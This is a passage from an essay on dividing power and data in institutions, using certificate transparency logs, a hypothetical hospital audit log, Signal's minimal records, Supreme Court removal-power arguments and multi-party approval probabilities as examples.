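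The logs expose a false certificate only if somebody checks them. In September 2025 Cloudflare acknowledged that a Croatian issuer had produced 12 unauthorised certificates for one of its best-known addresses, starting in February 2024. They were in the public logs, but Cloudflare had missed them.

A hospital could send the root hash of its audit log to ten neighbouring hospitals every hour. It would add a random number to each entry before hashing, so that outsiders could not recover the entry by guessing. If a director deleted the record of a search for a nurse's messages, the log would no longer match the roots already sent, and if she stopped sending roots, the other hospitals would see a gap. She might still avoid recording the search in the first place, so the search service should not run a search until the log has returned a signed promise to record it.

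### Data that nobody has collected

A technical limit can withstand a legal demand. In 2016, a grand jury demanded information from the messaging service Signal about two telephone numbers. For the one that had an account, Signal could supply only the dates when the user joined and last connected, because it kept little else. An official, intruder or new owner could not have obtained more from its records.

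The limit covers only the past, because whoever controls the software can begin collecting data tomorrow, perhaps through an update that users install without reading. Outside inspection of updates would reveal the change, and a hospital could require several signatures before its services recorded anything new. Whoever began collecting still couldn't rebuild the missing history, but neither could an honest investigator who needed it.

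### Does a lasting division block repair and democratic change?

In his *Slaughter* opinion, quoted by Texas Standard, Chief Justice John Roberts argued that subordinates who use the president's power can remain accountable to him, and he to the people, only if he can dismiss them. The argument is strong for officials who give orders, since voters cannot remove them directly. It is much weaker for an overseer that only reads files and publishes findings, because a president who disagrees can ignore its advice and explain why.

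Congress still has other ways to divide power. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a large majority that includes a member of the minority party, before an agency acts. It warns that such rules may slow the agency or stop it from acting. The rules also make mistakes harder to undo. Justice Neil Gorsuch expects Congress would need a veto-proof majority to take back powers it has granted.

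Requiring more parties to approve changes makes a harmful merger less likely, but it also blocks some useful repairs. Suppose a hospital's director has a 30 per cent chance each year of wanting a harmful merger. If she can order it alone, the division has about a 3 per cent chance of surviving ten years (0.7¹⁰). If two other parties must also agree, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of doing so, the yearly risk falls to 2.7 per cent and the chance of surviving ten years rises to about 76 per cent. But if each of the three has a 90 per cent chance of approving a useful repair, all three will approve it only 73 per cent of the time. If the director appoints the other two, most of the protection disappears, though the extra approvals are still required.

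The hospital can reduce this conflict by making it harder to expand a service's authority than to limit it. A single administrator could narrow a permission, shorten the time the hospital keeps data or repair a fault within the existing limits. Giving one service another's permissions would need independent approvals, public notice and a 30-day wait. In an emergency the hospital could merge services at once, but the merger would lapse after three days unless it received those approvals. Changing these rules would need the same procedure, because otherwise the director could abolish the wait first. The elected or appointed board could still choose an integrated design.

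Congress has combined data in roughly this way. In December 2020 it voted to let the Treasury check payments against Social Security's full death records for three years. In January 2025 the Treasury reported that the first five months of checks had prevented or recovered $31 million in improper payments. The law stated its purpose, set an expiry date, and did not open the rest of Social Security's files. It also took three years to come into effect, and payments to dead people continued during that time.
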